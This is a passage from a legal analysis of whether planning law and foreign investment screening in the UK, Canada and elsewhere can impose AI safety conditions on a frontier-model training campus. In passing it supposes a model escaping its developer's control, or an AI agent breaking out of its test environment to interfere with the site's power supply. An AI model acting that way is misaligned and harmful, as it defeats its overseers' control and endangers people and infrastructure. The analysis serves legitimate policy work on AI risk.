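A council's best reply is that planning has always dealt with dangerous and disruptive uses of land. The harm can be distant or unusual. In *Stringer v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court accepted that a planning authority could refuse permission for houses because they would interfere with the radio telescope at Jodrell Bank. The harm can also come from the people who use a building rather than the building itself. In *West Midlands Probation Committee v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1997), an inspector refused permission to extend a bail hostel because its residents had caused trouble in the neighbourhood and local people feared more of it. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal, treating the residents' behaviour as a consequence of using the land as a bail hostel.

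Public fear can be relevant to a planning decision even when it has little scientific basis. The Court of Appeal held in *Newport County Borough Council v Secretary of State for Wales* (1997) that genuine local fear of a chemical waste plant could be a material consideration, even though the experts thought the plant was safe.

On this view, a frontier training campus is a use of land with characteristic dangers, like a hostel or a chemical plant. It might attract saboteurs or foreign spies, and a model that escaped its developer's control would have escaped from that site. The argument works reasonably well for physical security, such as fences and guards, but less well for the model's conduct. In the hostel case the neighbours bore the harm, and in the Jodrell Bank case the houses would disrupt the work of an observatory at a fixed location nearby. A dangerous model's victims could be anywhere,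 and refusing permission would not make them safer if the developer trained the same model in another county.

The law on hazardous substances also helps the company. A site that stores large quantities of chlorine or liquefied gas needs a special consent, usually from the council. Parliament created that consent in a separate statute, the Planning (Hazardous Substances) Act 1990. Under the Act, the council can attach conditions on how the site keeps or uses a substance only if the Health and Safety Executive has recommended them. Parliament evidently did not want councils to set such conditions without expert advice. No statute gives the AI Security Institute a comparable role.

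Planning authorities are also supposed to leave specialist risks to specialist regulators. In *Gateshead Metropolitan Borough Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1994), the council opposed a clinical waste incinerator because of public concern about dioxins. The Court of Appeal agreed that emissions were a material planning consideration, but held that the Secretary of State could grant permission and trust the pollution inspectorate to control them. Under current national policy, councils should assume that pollution regulators will do their job.

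The courts took a similar approach to mobile-phone masts. An inspector refused permission for a mast near schools in Harrogate because parents feared for their children's health, although its emissions met international guidelines. Government policy was that a mast meeting the guidelines should not normally need further health checks in the planning system. The Court of Appeal held in *T-Mobile v First Secretary of State* (2004) that the inspector had not properly justified departing from that policy. Under current policy, which goes further, councils should not set their own health safeguards for masts.

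In each of these cases, another body or standard covered the risk, so they are a weaker objection to AI conditions than they look. Britain has no regulator of frontier models for a council to duplicate, though that could change if Parliament accepts the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. However, a gap in regulation does not widen the purposes of planning law, and *Wright* would still be an obstacle for the council.

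### What the national route adds

A development consent order can do more than a planning condition. Under section 120 of the Planning Act 2008, it may impose "requirements in connection with the development", including any that could have been conditions of the consents it replaces. It may also require the approval of the Secretary of State "or any other person", so an order for the English campus could make its security plan subject to approval by the AI Security Institute. The order can deal with matters "ancillary to" the development, authorise compulsory purchase, and apply, modify or exclude other statutes. Breaching the order without a reasonable excuse is itself an offence under section 161, whereas a council that finds a breach of a planning condition must normally serve a notice first.

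These powers make an AI requirement easier to write and enforce, and slightly easier to defend. The Secretary of State may consider any matter they think "important and relevant", which seems broader than "material consideration", and a minister can represent national interests that a council cannot. But a requirement must be connected with the development, and a court would interpret "important and relevant" in the context of an Act about infrastructure. National policy for energy projects also limits requirements to the same six tests that apply to planning conditions. The power to apply other statutes would not help, because Britain has no AI testing statute for an order to apply.

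A national policy statement could strengthen the government's position, because once ministers designate one, the Secretary of State must generally follow it when deciding applications. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a minister explained that the government opened the national route before it had a statement for data centres because designation takes time. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published its *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027.

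The draft sets a threshold of 100 MW, measured by the rated load of the computing equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026). The English campus would easily exceed it. Since the national route is optional, the threshold probably determines only which projects may use it. A developer that disliked a safety requirement on the national route might apply to the council instead, although the Secretary of State could call in that application.

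According to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), the draft also contains a presumption in favour of development consent, which a new Commons committee plans to examine at its first evidence session on 7 December. The presumption would make it harder to refuse a campus on the grounds that its tenant declined testing, but it would not necessarily prevent ministers from attaching requirements to a consent.

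In UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026), the committee asks whether the draft statement has a robust framework for "identifying, assessing and mitigating security and resilience risks" and whether the policy can accommodate changes in how companies use data centres. The other questions concern matters such as energy, water, protected land and local jobs. None mentions model testing or AI incidents, but anyone who wants the statement to cover them can submit evidence until 21 December.

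If ministers added AI security to the final statement, a company could no longer say that an official had made up the subject just for its application. It could still argue, relying on *Wright* and the Laker Airways judgment, that policy cannot extend the Act's scope. A requirement to protect the site against model theft would probably survive that argument because it concerns the security of the infrastructure, but a requirement to test models before release probably would not.

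### What courts have policed so far

The first legal challenge to an English data-centre consent concerned energy and water. Buckinghamshire Council had twice refused permission for a data centre at Woodlands Park in Iver, according to Gowling WLG. The government approved the 90 MW scheme on appeal in 2025. Foxglove, a campaigning non-profit, and the charity Global Action Plan then sought judicial review, arguing that ministers had failed to consider the climate impact of the electricity the data centre would use (Reuters, *UK court gives go-ahead to challenge to large data centre*, 2026).

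In January 2026 the government admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash its decision. The developer continued to contest the claim, and the High Court allowed it to proceed, as the claimants' solicitors, Leigh Day, report in *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026). The error concerned environmental impact assessment, the formal study required for large projects likely to have significant environmental effects. Ministers had decided that the scheme did not need one because the developer would take steps to limit the damage. But the permission did not require those steps, as the law firm Burges Salmon explains. By April 2026 the project had gained renewable-energy commitments, which Global Action Plan welcomed while complaining that residents would still have to put up with the data centre.

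An official who approves a campus partly because its tenant has a good safety framework could make the same mistake. The official should rely on the framework only if the consent lawfully secures it.

Campaigners might also try to use environmental assessment to bring AI risk into the decision. In *Finch* (2024), the Supreme Court held by three votes to two that Surrey County Council had to assess the emissions from burning the oil that new wells would produce, even though the oil would be burned elsewhere. By analogy, a council might have to assess the harm that a model trained on the campus could do elsewhere. But the majority relied on the near certainty that someone would burn the oil, and contrasted oil with materials such as steel, whose uses nobody can predict. A model that the tenant has not yet designed is much more like steel. Even if a claim succeeded, the council would only have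 to assess the harm properly, and could then still grant permission.

### Canadian municipalities

Canadian municipalities have only the planning powers their province gives them, and the powers Ontario grants are better suited to stopping data centres than to regulating what happens inside them. *Ontario Releases Draft Data Centre Playbook for Public Comment* (wildlaw.ca, 2026) reports that on 11 August 2026 the town of Oakville passed an interim control by-law pausing data-centre development for one year. Hamilton and Burlington declined to impose a pause.

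An interim control by-law is a quick but blunt way to pause development. Under section 38 of Ontario's Planning Act, a council can pass one without notice or a hearing if it has ordered a study of its land-use policies for the area. The pause can last a year, and the council can extend it to two years in total. Only the provincial minister can appeal the original by-law, but others can appeal an extension. After the by-law expires, the council normally cannot impose another on the same land for three years.

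A pause gives a town time to rewrite its zoning rules, but the new rules must regulate land use. A town can ban data centres from an area or limit their size and noise, but it would struggle to allow only those whose tenants submit to AI testing. In *Bell v. The Queen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a zoning by-law from North York, near Toronto, that allowed only members of one family to share certain homes. The court objected that the by-law regulated who the occupants were instead of how they used the building. Site plan control lets Ontario councils approve the layout of a development and attach conditions to it. It expressly excludes interior design and most of the interior layout, so it is unlikely to give councils authority over software.

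Oakville would also face the objection that defeated Vancouver's boycott of Shell, because a condition on model releases would mainly govern conduct outside the town. The pause avoids that objection because the town can justify it on local grounds such as power, water and noise. A frontier developer might offer safety commitments, hoping to end the pause early, but the council would have no clear power to enforce them through zoning. The province can also overrule the town, because a minister's zoning order prevails over an interim control by-law where the two conflict.

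## Does foreign investment screening reach a newly built data centre?

A planning condition binds everyone on the site but has to serve a planning purpose. Investment screening gives ministers more discretion, because it exists largely to protect national security and courts tend to defer to ministers on that subject, but most countries designed it for takeovers. A takeover has a target company, a seller and a completion date, so officials know what they are reviewing and when. A cloud company that builds a campus on an empty field buys no existing business, so it may be unclear whether it has done anything that officials can review.

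### Trigger events in the UK

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can intervene only if a "trigger event" has happened, is in progress or is planned. A trigger event happens when someone gains control of an asset or of an entity, such as a company or partnership.

An investor gains control of an entity when its holding of shares or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%. It also gains control if it acquires enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution, or a stake that lets it materially influence the entity's policy. A foreign company counts as an entity if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. The American frontier developer at the English campus would therefore count.

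The rules on assets are broader. Under the Act, an asset can be land, moveable property, or information with economic value, such as source code, algorithms or software. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring any right that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how it is used. The Act sets no minimum price. A greenfield project always involves acquiring assets, even if it involves no takeover.

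The cloud company would gain nothing by acting through an English subsidiary, because the Act applies to British buyers too. In 2025-26, acquirers associated with the UK featured in 52% of the cases that ministers examined in depth and American ones in 23%, according to Dan Spacie in RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary for the defence think tank. (The categories overlap, since one deal can have several acquirers.)

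### Mandatory notices and ministerial call-ins

Only some trigger events need approval in advance. A buyer must notify the government before it crosses one of the share or voting thresholds in an entity that carries on listed activities in the UK. The list covers 17 sensitive sectors, including defence, energy, AI and data infrastructure. The law firm Reed Smith notes that a deal of this kind completed without approval is void and that the buyer has committed a criminal offence. Notice is not currently mandatory for gaining control of an asset or for acquiring a stake that brings only material influence.

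For these other events, the government relies on its power to call a transaction in for review. The minister must reasonably suspect that the event has created, or may create, a risk to national security. The minister must act within six months of learning about the event and within five years of it happening, although the five-year limit does not apply to a deal that is void for lack of approval. Each event can normally be called in only once.

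A company that does not want five years of uncertainty can send a voluntary notice, and banks lending billions of pounds to a campus might well insist on one. Once the government accepts a mandatory or voluntary notice, it has 30 working days to call the deal in or clear it. The minister can reopen a cleared deal if the company gave false or misleading information that materially affected the decision.

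### The English campus, step by step

The project begins when the American cloud company sets up its English subsidiary. It is debatable whether this step is a trigger event. The company ends up with all the shares, which looks like gaining control of an entity, but the Act refers to a shareholding that "increases", and a founding shareholder may have held 100% from the subsidiary's first day. Either way, the step would not require a mandatory notice, because a new shell company carries on none of the listed activities.

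The land purchase is a clearer case. The subsidiary acquires a right to use land in England, so ministers can call the purchase in, even before it completes. Site developers often start with an option to buy, which they exercise only if they get planning permission. Under the Act, whether an option means that a purchase is in contemplation depends on all the circumstances, including how likely the buyer is to go ahead. A company with planning permission and a grid connection would find it hard to argue that it might not go ahead.

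The minister would still have to link the purchase to a security risk. That is easy if the field overlooks a naval base, but much harder if the concern is an AI model that nobody has designed yet and that would be trained by a tenant the subsidiary may not have chosen.

The lease to the frontier developer suits the government better. The developer becomes the acquirer because it gains a right to use the building, and by then officials know who the tenant is and roughly what it plans to do. The Act also lets the minister demand information from an acquirer of UK land even if it is based abroad. The request must be proportionate and connected with the minister's functions under the Act, but it could go directly to the developer's head office in the United States.

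The developer might instead rent computing capacity without signing a lease. The chips are moveable property, and a contract for exclusive use of a hall full of them is arguably a right "in relation to" those chips, which would give the developer control of an asset. On that reading, a small business that rents one chip for an afternoon also gains control of an asset. A court might prefer a narrower interpretation, or it might decide that the national security test already excludes trivial cases. Even the possibility that screening reaches such a customer is an advantage over planning law, where a customer with no interest in the land cannot sign a planning obligation.

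Buying the chips is also a trigger event on the Act's wording, since the only general exception is for individuals buying things outside their trade or business. A minister would struggle to explain how an American company installing American chips in England makes Britain less safe. But owners replace their chips every few years, and each purchase is a new event with its own time limits. Extending the lease may also be a new event, if it lets the tenant use more of the site. Ministers might therefore still be able to call in a chip purchase or lease extension seven years after the land purchase, when it is too late to review the land purchase itself.

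Finally, suppose the cloud company sells 30% of the subsidiary to a foreign investment fund. This is a trigger event because the stake exceeds 25%, and the sector list determines whether the fund needs approval in advance. If the fund bought only 20%, it would not have to notify the government, and ministers could call the deal in only if the stake gave the fund material influence. The same rules apply to the frontier developer, so an investor that acquires more than 25% of its shares might have to notify the British government if the developer's work on the campus falls within the AI sector.

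| Step | Trigger event? | Mandatory notice? | Acquirer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subsidiary | Debatable | No | Cloud company |
| Land purchase | Yes | No | Cloud subsidiary |
| Lease | Yes | No | Frontier developer |
| Chip purchases | Yes, on the Act's wording | No | Whoever buys the chips |
| Sale of a 30% stake in the subsidiary | Yes | Depends on the sector list | Investment fund |

This list does not include the release of a new model. A developer that trains a model itself does not acquire it from anyone, so there is probably no trigger event, however dangerous the model. If the developer licensed the model to the cloud company for sale to British customers, ministers could in theory call in the licence, but as the acquisition of a right to use software by the cloud company, not by the developer. A developer that sold access directly from its own systems would not need such a licence.

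Ministers could make the regime stricter without a new Act. Section 6 allows them to extend mandatory notification by regulation to specified kinds of asset. They could, for instance, require approval before anyone buys or leases land for a data centre above a certain size. The government would then no longer have to notice the purchase or lease and decide to call it in.

### The 2026 reforms

On 12 March 2026, the UK government instead announced new definitions for several of the sensitive sectors, following a consultation that drew 41 responses. Its formal response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), contains the details.

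The existing data infrastructure sector covers companies that handle data for public authorities. A campus that serves one private AI developer probably falls outside it. The new definition will include all data centres operated by third parties and certain cloud and managed service providers. Several respondents asked the government to exempt centres too small to affect national security. It refused, because a small centre can be critical to a particular service and one buyer could acquire many small centres.

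The English campus appears to fit the new definition, because the cloud subsidiary operates it for another company. If so, the fund buying 30% of the subsidiary would need approval before completing the purchase. A data centre that a frontier developer built and ran only for itself would seem not to count as "third-party operated", though much will depend on the wording of the regulations.

The AI sector will be narrowed to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems, leaving out most of those that only use them. A frontier developer creates AI systems, so it should still be covered. Some respondents also wanted the testing part of the definition to cover only sensitive work, such as safety and security testing of frontier models, and the government promised to reconsider which kinds of testing to include. This part affects who needs approval to buy a company that tests models, but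 it does not require developers to have their models tested.

Neither change makes building a data centre notifiable. The mandatory rules will still apply only when someone gains control of an entity that already carries on a listed activity.

The reforms also need secondary legislation. Until then the existing rules stay in force, according to the UK Government's press release for the March announcement, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) said only that the government "intends" to lay the regulations before Parliament. On 28 September 2026, Spacie described the changes as subject to secondary legislation. This suggests the old definitions still applied at the end of September, and a buyer completing a deal after that date should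 check whether the new ones have taken effect.

The government also plans to exempt internal reorganisations. The law firm Freshfields, in *UK decides to reboot investment screening* (2026), noted that the March response had left this promise out, but the Cabinet Office repeated it in July. The exemption would probably let the cloud company move the campus between its subsidiaries without a mandatory notice.

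### How often British ministers intervene

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before. Of these, 1,135 were mandatory and 147 voluntary, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The other 42 were applications to validate deals that the parties had completed without the required approval.

Most deals pass quickly, with officials clearing 95.6% of the notifications they reviewed. The proportion called in has stayed at about 4.5% for three years. In 2025-26, ministers issued 60 call-in notices and made nine final orders, of which one blocked a deal and eight attached conditions. The Cabinet Office reports that data infrastructure was among the three sectors with the most final orders, so ministers already treat ownership of data facilities as a security matter.

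A greenfield campus would usually enter this system through a voluntary notice or because officials found it themselves. Only six of the 60 call-ins came from officials monitoring the market for deals that nobody had notified, according to the law firm Bristows. But officials would probably notice a 500 MW campus, especially when the company is also asking ministers for planning consent and help with a grid connection.

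### Canada screens new businesses directly

If the cloud company built the same campus in Canada, the government's power to review it would not depend on a land purchase or lease, because the Investment Canada Act treats setting up a new business as an investment. A foreign investor must notify the federal government before setting up the business or within 30 days afterwards. *Foreign Investment in Canada* (2026), a guide by the law firm Blakes, states that national security review applies to greenfield investments of any size.

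A Canadian business must have a place of business in Canada, people working there and assets used in the business, and a working campus has all three. Once the investor files a notification, the Minister of Industry has 45 days to begin a security review or warn that one may follow, and the whole process can take 200 days or more, according to Davies' *Investment Canada Act Guide for Foreign Investors in Canada* (2026). At the end, the federal cabinet can order the investor to wind up the new business. Investors therefore have a strong reason to file early, because a company that files only once the campus is running could lose a finished building.

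Outside the cultural industries, the Act does not treat a venture as a new Canadian business if it is related to one the investor already runs in Canada. The large American cloud companies already have Canadian data centres, so another campus might count as an expansion and need no notification.

The power to review investments on security grounds is wider than the duty to notify them. It also covers setting up an entity that operates at least partly in Canada and has a place of operations, workers or assets there. If the cloud company creates a new subsidiary for the campus, the government can probably review it even if the company did not have to notify, and has up to five years to start. If the company builds through a subsidiary it already owns, it may avoid notification and review.

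If the frontier developer sets up a Canadian company with staff and equipment on the campus, it has probably established a business of its own, which the government can review separately. If it stays in California and only rents computing power from the campus, it may not have established a Canadian business.

Canada used this power against ByteDance in 2024. After reviewing the company's establishment of a Canadian subsidiary for TikTok, the government ordered it to wind up the Canadian business. The government changed its decision in 2026 and let TikTok continue operating there, according to Davies. Like an order against a campus, the 2024 order would have had a limited effect. It would have closed TikTok's Canadian offices, but Canadians could still have used the app.

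New Canadian businesses accounted for 240 of the 1,138 filings the government handled in the year to March 2025, according to Fasken's *Key Takeaways from the Annual Report*. American investors made 60.4% of all filings. Thirty investments went through an extended security review, which took 155 days on average. The government took no further action on 14 of them and allowed six on the basis of undertakings (binding promises from the investor). Investors withdrew another nine, and the cabinet ordered one business to wind up. Fasken does not separate new businesses from acquisitions in these outcomes.

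Canada is also introducing a duty to file before closing a deal in certain sensitive sectors. Parliament approved the duty in March 2024 as part of Bill C-34. Other parts of the bill took effect that September, but the filing duty needs regulations that name the sectors. In October 2026, the Canadian Mining Journal's *New critical path for critical minerals deals* reported that the government expected to publish the regulations for consultation that autumn and bring them into force in early 2027. Blakes expects the list to include AI and critical infrastructure.

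The new duty probably won't change much for a greenfield campus. According to Davies, it covers people who acquire control of a Canadian business, or acquire part of an entity and gain rights such as access to confidential technical information or a board seat. The cloud company could still report a new business up to 30 days after establishing it, though a fund that later buys into the campus might have to file in advance.

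Canada therefore has the stronger power when a project starts, because it can review the new business as a whole. The UK has to review assets individually, but it gets further chances to do so when the tenant signs new leases and the owner replaces equipment. Those later chances could be valuable to a government worried about models that a developer will release years after the campus opens.

### Australia, the EU and Japan

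Since 2021, foreign investors in Australia have needed approval before starting a "national security business", whatever its value. The definition draws on critical-infrastructure law, which classifies data centres largely by their customers. A centre that mainly stores or processes data for government could qualify, while one that trains models for a single private developer might not. But foreign buyers generally need approval to buy vacant commercial land at any price, so the Australian government would probably review a data-centre project before construction.

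In the EU, member states make the screening decisions. The revised EU regulation that negotiators agreed in December 2025 obliges every member state to screen foreign investment in a minimum set of sensitive sectors, but largely leaves each state to decide whether to include greenfield projects. Denmark already requires many investors from outside the EU to get authorisation before setting up a company in a sensitive sector. German screening has concentrated on acquisitions of existing companies, so a cloud company that builds from scratch has been much less exposed to it.

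Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers foreign investors who take shares in an unlisted Japanese company or open a branch. In designated sectors, which include information-processing services, they generally have to file before they invest. A foreign cloud company that formed a Japanese subsidiary to run a data centre would probably have to file before investing.

| Host state | Does screening cover a greenfield data centre? | When must the investor file? |
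|---|---|---|
| UK | Indirectly, through land, leases and equipment | No duty to file, but ministers can call in the transactions |
| Canada | Yes, if it is a new business; an expansion may escape | Before, or up to 30 days after |
| Australia | Yes, if it is a national security business; land purchases also count | Before starting the business or buying the land |
| EU | Depends on the member state: Denmark covers some projects, while Germany has focused on acquisitions | Depends on the member state |
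| Japan | Probably, if it falls in a designated sector | Before investing |

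## What conditions can investment screening impose, and do AI risks count as national security?

If ministers call in the frontier developer's lease of the English campus, they can attach conditions, including audits, incident reports and access for testing. Each condition must address a national security risk that arises from the lease. The developer can argue that the danger from an AI model does not arise from the lease, because the model might be just as dangerous if it were trained in Texas.

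### What a British final order can require

After calling in a deal, the government has 30 working days to assess it. It can take another 45 working days if it needs them, and longer if the acquirer agrees. The minister must then either clear the deal or make a final order, which can impose conditions on the deal, block it or unwind it.

Section 26 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* sets two tests for making an order. The minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a trigger event has happened or is planned, and that a risk to national security has arisen or would arise from it. The minister must also reasonably consider the terms of the order necessary and proportionate to deal with that risk.

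An order that passes these tests can contain almost any provision, including requiring any person to do or stop doing particular things and appointing someone to supervise a company's activities. On the English campus, one order could in principle bind both the cloud subsidiary and the tenant. Breaching an order without a reasonable excuse is an offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, and the government can fine a business £10 million or 5% of its turnover, whichever is higher. The minister must keep an order under review and can vary or revoke it, but it need not have an end date, so it could still apply when the tenant releases a new model years after moving in.

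Some published orders already resemble the AI conditions. In September 2025, ministers let the American company IonQ buy Oxford Ionics, which makes quantum computers. IonQ had to keep current and future generations of the hardware in the UK for independent assessment and validation under government programmes or contracts, according to GovConExec's *UK Approves IonQ’s $1B Acquisition of Oxford Ionics With Security Conditions*. This is the closest precedent for the testing condition, because it binds an American company and covers future machines. But it only keeps the hardware available to assessors for government programmes or contracts, whereas the testing condition would also cover models that the government has no plans to use.

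In May 2024 ministers cleared a merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three on terms closer to the reporting condition. The merged company had to set up a national security committee, with a technical group to monitor cyber, physical and personnel security, and both must regularly update the government. A government-approved auditor reviews the company's plans for moving customers between networks, according to ISPreview's *Government Security Review Clears Vodafone and Three UK Merger* (2024).

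Ministers went further when the French energy company EDF bought a General Electric business that supports the Royal Navy's propulsion systems. The UK Government's *Acquisition of GE Oil & Gas Marine & Industrial UK Ltd* (2023) lists physical and information security requirements, a government observer on the board and a committee to oversee compliance. If a serious breach jeopardises critical defence programmes, the government can take over the relevant part of the business. A similar order for the English campus could set standards for protecting AI models from theft. However, EDF's order does not regulate the safety of a product sold to the public.

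Ministers rarely make final orders. They made nine in 2025-26, down from 17 the year before, according to *UK Investment Screening* (2026) by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. Three of the nine concerned data infrastructure. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), last updated in April 2026, lists no deal involving a frontier AI developer, so an order with AI safety conditions would be new.

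### Canadian orders and undertakings

In Canada, Part IV.1 of the Investment Canada Act governs security reviews. If the federal cabinet finds that an investment would injure national security, it can take any measures it considers advisable to protect that security, including forbidding the investment, allowing it on conditions or ordering the investor to give up the business. Since September 2024, the Minister of Industry has also been able to impose temporary conditions during a review and, after consulting the public safety minister, end the review by accepting undertakings.

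The TikTok case shows how much the government can obtain this way. TikTok challenged the 2024 order to wind up its Canadian business, and a Federal Court judge set the order aside in January 2026. Both sides had agreed to that outcome, and the court never examined the substance of the dispute, as law professor Geist (2026) points out. After a new review, the minister allowed the investment in March in return for binding undertakings.

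TikTok promised new controls on access to Canadians' data, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026). An independent monitor will audit and continuously verify those controls. TikTok also promised better protection for children, in line with the findings of a privacy investigation. A security review can evidently produce promises about product safety that have little to do with espionage. But TikTok agreed to these terms to stay in Canada, and no court has decided whether the cabinet could have imposed them.

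Canada has a second kind of investment review, in which the minister decides whether a foreign takeover is likely to be of "net benefit" to the country. The minister considers factors such as jobs, productivity, technological development and the government's industrial policies, and buyers usually offer undertakings to win approval. One advantage of this test for AI safety is that the minister does not have to identify a security risk. A buyer could offer safety testing as part of its contribution to Canadian technology.

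Net-benefit review covers acquisitions of existing businesses, but it covers new businesses only in the cultural sector, so it would not apply to a greenfield campus. It would apply if the cloud company bought a Canadian data-centre operator large enough to meet the threshold, which changes every year and was C$2.079 billion for private American buyers in 2025.

Enforcement can also be slow. U.S. Steel gave undertakings on production and employment when it bought the Canadian steelmaker Stelco in 2007. The government sued in 2009, alleging that the company had broken them, and settled in 2011 in return for new commitments.

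### How English courts have reviewed final orders

Two companies have taken the British government to court over orders to sell a business, and both lost. The first was LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen. In January 2021 it paid £100 for a dormant company that became Upp, a fibre broadband start-up in East Anglia. A senior official had told the group a month earlier that she could not imagine ministers calling the deal in for review. They did so in May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and that December they ordered LetterOne to sell its entire stake.

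Officials had also drawn up milder conditions, which would have limited LetterOne's access to Upp's information and sites and required a government-approved auditor to check compliance. Telecoms experts at the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that these conditions would not meaningfully reduce the risk.

In *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (2024), the High Court upheld the order. Mrs Justice Farbey reasoned that Parliament had entrusted ministers with assessing security risks, and that they have access to expertise that judges lack. She also accepted that ministers could consider the cost of supervision. Even with an auditor, officials had expected to review Upp's activities at least quarterly. A similar cost would count against imposing AI conditions, because the AI Security Institute would need staff to test the models and read the incident reports.

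LetterOne also argued that ministers should have used telecoms security law instead. The judge said that those powers served different purposes and that the choice of statute was a matter for ministers. A frontier developer would therefore struggle to defeat a final order by arguing that AI rules would fit better in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The Court of Appeal dismissed LetterOne's appeal in November 2025 (New Law Journal, *Law digests*, 2025). It found no clear European human rights authority that requires a state to compensate an owner for value lost in such a forced sale, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal clarifies compensation rights under the National Security and Investment*.

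The second case concerned FTDI, a chip designer registered in Glasgow. Chinese state-backed investors bought 80.2% of it in December 2021, and in November 2024 ministers ordered them to sell, partly because the owners could use FTDI's products to disrupt critical infrastructure. The High Court upheld the order in *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025). It accepted that conditions on FTDI's management would reduce the risk, but gave great weight to the minister's view that only a sale would reduce it enough.

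In both cases, however, the court decided for itself whether the procedure was fair and the order proportionate, although Farbey acknowledged that in practice her review of proportionality differed little from an ordinary rationality test. In the FTDI case, the court held that the six-month deadline for a call-in can start when officials in the Investment Security Unit, which runs the screening system, learn of the deal. It rejected the government's argument that only the minister's personal knowledge counts. It also held that the order's "formulaic" reasons breached the Act, but that the breach did not invalidate the order because the minister had proper reasons in the file.

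A developer challenging an AI condition is therefore unlikely to win by disputing how dangerous frontier models are. It has a better chance if it disputes what the Act means, because the court decides that question itself.

### The case for treating AI safety as national security

Neither the British nor the Canadian Act defines national security, which lets governments respond to new threats. In *Rehman*, a 2001 deportation case, the House of Lords accepted that activities aimed at another country can endanger Britain's security. A threat does not have to start in the host state or target it directly.

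Official policy also treats AI as relevant to security reviews. British ministers list AI and data infrastructure as sensitive sectors and have said they expect to call in deals that could affect critical infrastructure. Under Canada's guidelines, officials conducting security reviews should consider transfers of sensitive technology, including AI. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it to focus on risks such as the use of AI to carry out cyber-attacks or help make chemical or biological weapons.

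If the institute advised that a new model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, a British court would almost certainly accept that the model raised a national security issue. The same goes for the theft of such a model, or for a model that breaks out of its developer's control and attacks other computers. Other subjects that companies include under AI safety, such as biased hiring decisions or inaccurate medical advice, would be harder to justify as national security issues. A condition requiring the tenant to follow its entire safety framework would probably go too far, and officials should limit it to the parts about severe misuse, theft and loss of control.

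Governments put AI on their sector lists largely because a hostile buyer might acquire the technology or use it against them. The lists are therefore limited evidence that investment screening covers other AI risks. It is unclear, for example, whether screening can deal with a friendly company that develops a dangerous model of its own.

### Does the risk arise from the acquisition?

The developer's best argument is about causation:

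1. A final order can deal only with a risk that arises from the trigger event.
2. A risk arises from an acquisition only if the acquisition creates the risk or makes it worse.
3. A frontier model would be just as dangerous without this acquisition.
4. A final order therefore cannot deal with the dangers of frontier models.

The wording of section 26 and the Act's long title, which refers to risks "arising from the acquisition of control", support the first premise. A minister who ignored the link between the risk and the acquisition would be using investment law as a general AI safety law, and the company would also claim that the minister had acted for an improper purpose.

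Whether the acquisition must make the risk worse is less certain. No reported case has settled this, and LetterOne accepted that its purchase of Upp had created a security risk. Some official practice suggests that the acquisition need not make the risk worse. In April 2026 ministers attached conditions to the purchase of Manx Telecom, including a cyber security group and a senior executive to oversee it. The UK Government's notice, *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026), gives only one risk, which relates to Manx Telecom's role as a critical supplier to government departments, and does not suggest that the buyer was untrustworthy.

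The purchase of Manx Telecom did create some risk, because any new owner of a critical supplier could cut its security budget or drop the government as a customer. A court would probably require an acquisition to create at least some risk before ministers could impose conditions on it. Otherwise, ministers could use a company's office lease to regulate any dangerous product it makes.

The third premise is the weakest because it is true of only some risks. If the developer keeps a model on the English campus, a thief can steal it there, and that risk would not exist without the lease. The lease also affects the risk that an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and interferes with the campus's power supply. If the developer has a poor security record, leasing to it is also riskier than leasing to a more careful tenant.

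The premise is much stronger for harm that customers cause with a released model. Suppose the developer trains a model in Texas and sells access worldwide. A terrorist could misuse the model whether or not the developer also runs it in England. The government might reply that a 500 MW campus lets the developer train a more powerful model, or train it sooner. That could be true if the developer cannot get enough computing power elsewhere, but officials would need evidence of this when they made the order.

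The developer might also object that it has not yet designed the models in question, but this is less of a problem for ministers. They rejected the milder package for Upp partly because fibre networks can stay in place for up to three decades and Upp's was likely to grow. The court accepted that ministers can act on a predicted threat before it materialises.

### Is Canadian law more permissive?

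Canada's Act also requires a link between the investment and the risk, because the investment itself must be injurious to national security. But Canada reviews a new business as a whole, so officials can compare the country with and without the campus and do not have to trace each risk to a particular lease or chip purchase. The Canadian cabinet can also take measures it considers "advisable", whereas British ministers must reasonably consider an order necessary and proportionate.

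These differences help a Canadian government more with risks at the campus than with a model that the developer would release from Texas anyway. It is hard to call an investment injurious if stopping it would leave Canadians in the same danger. Canada's main advantage is practical, because an investor that wants to end a review can offer undertakings on subjects where the cabinet might have trouble imposing conditions by order. The investor will then find it hard to challenge them, having made them voluntarily.

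Canadian courts have given little guidance on these questions. Orders under Part IV.1 can be challenged only through judicial review in the federal courts, where a judge would probably apply the *Vavilov* standard, which is more deferential than the English approach.

### Which condition has the best chance?

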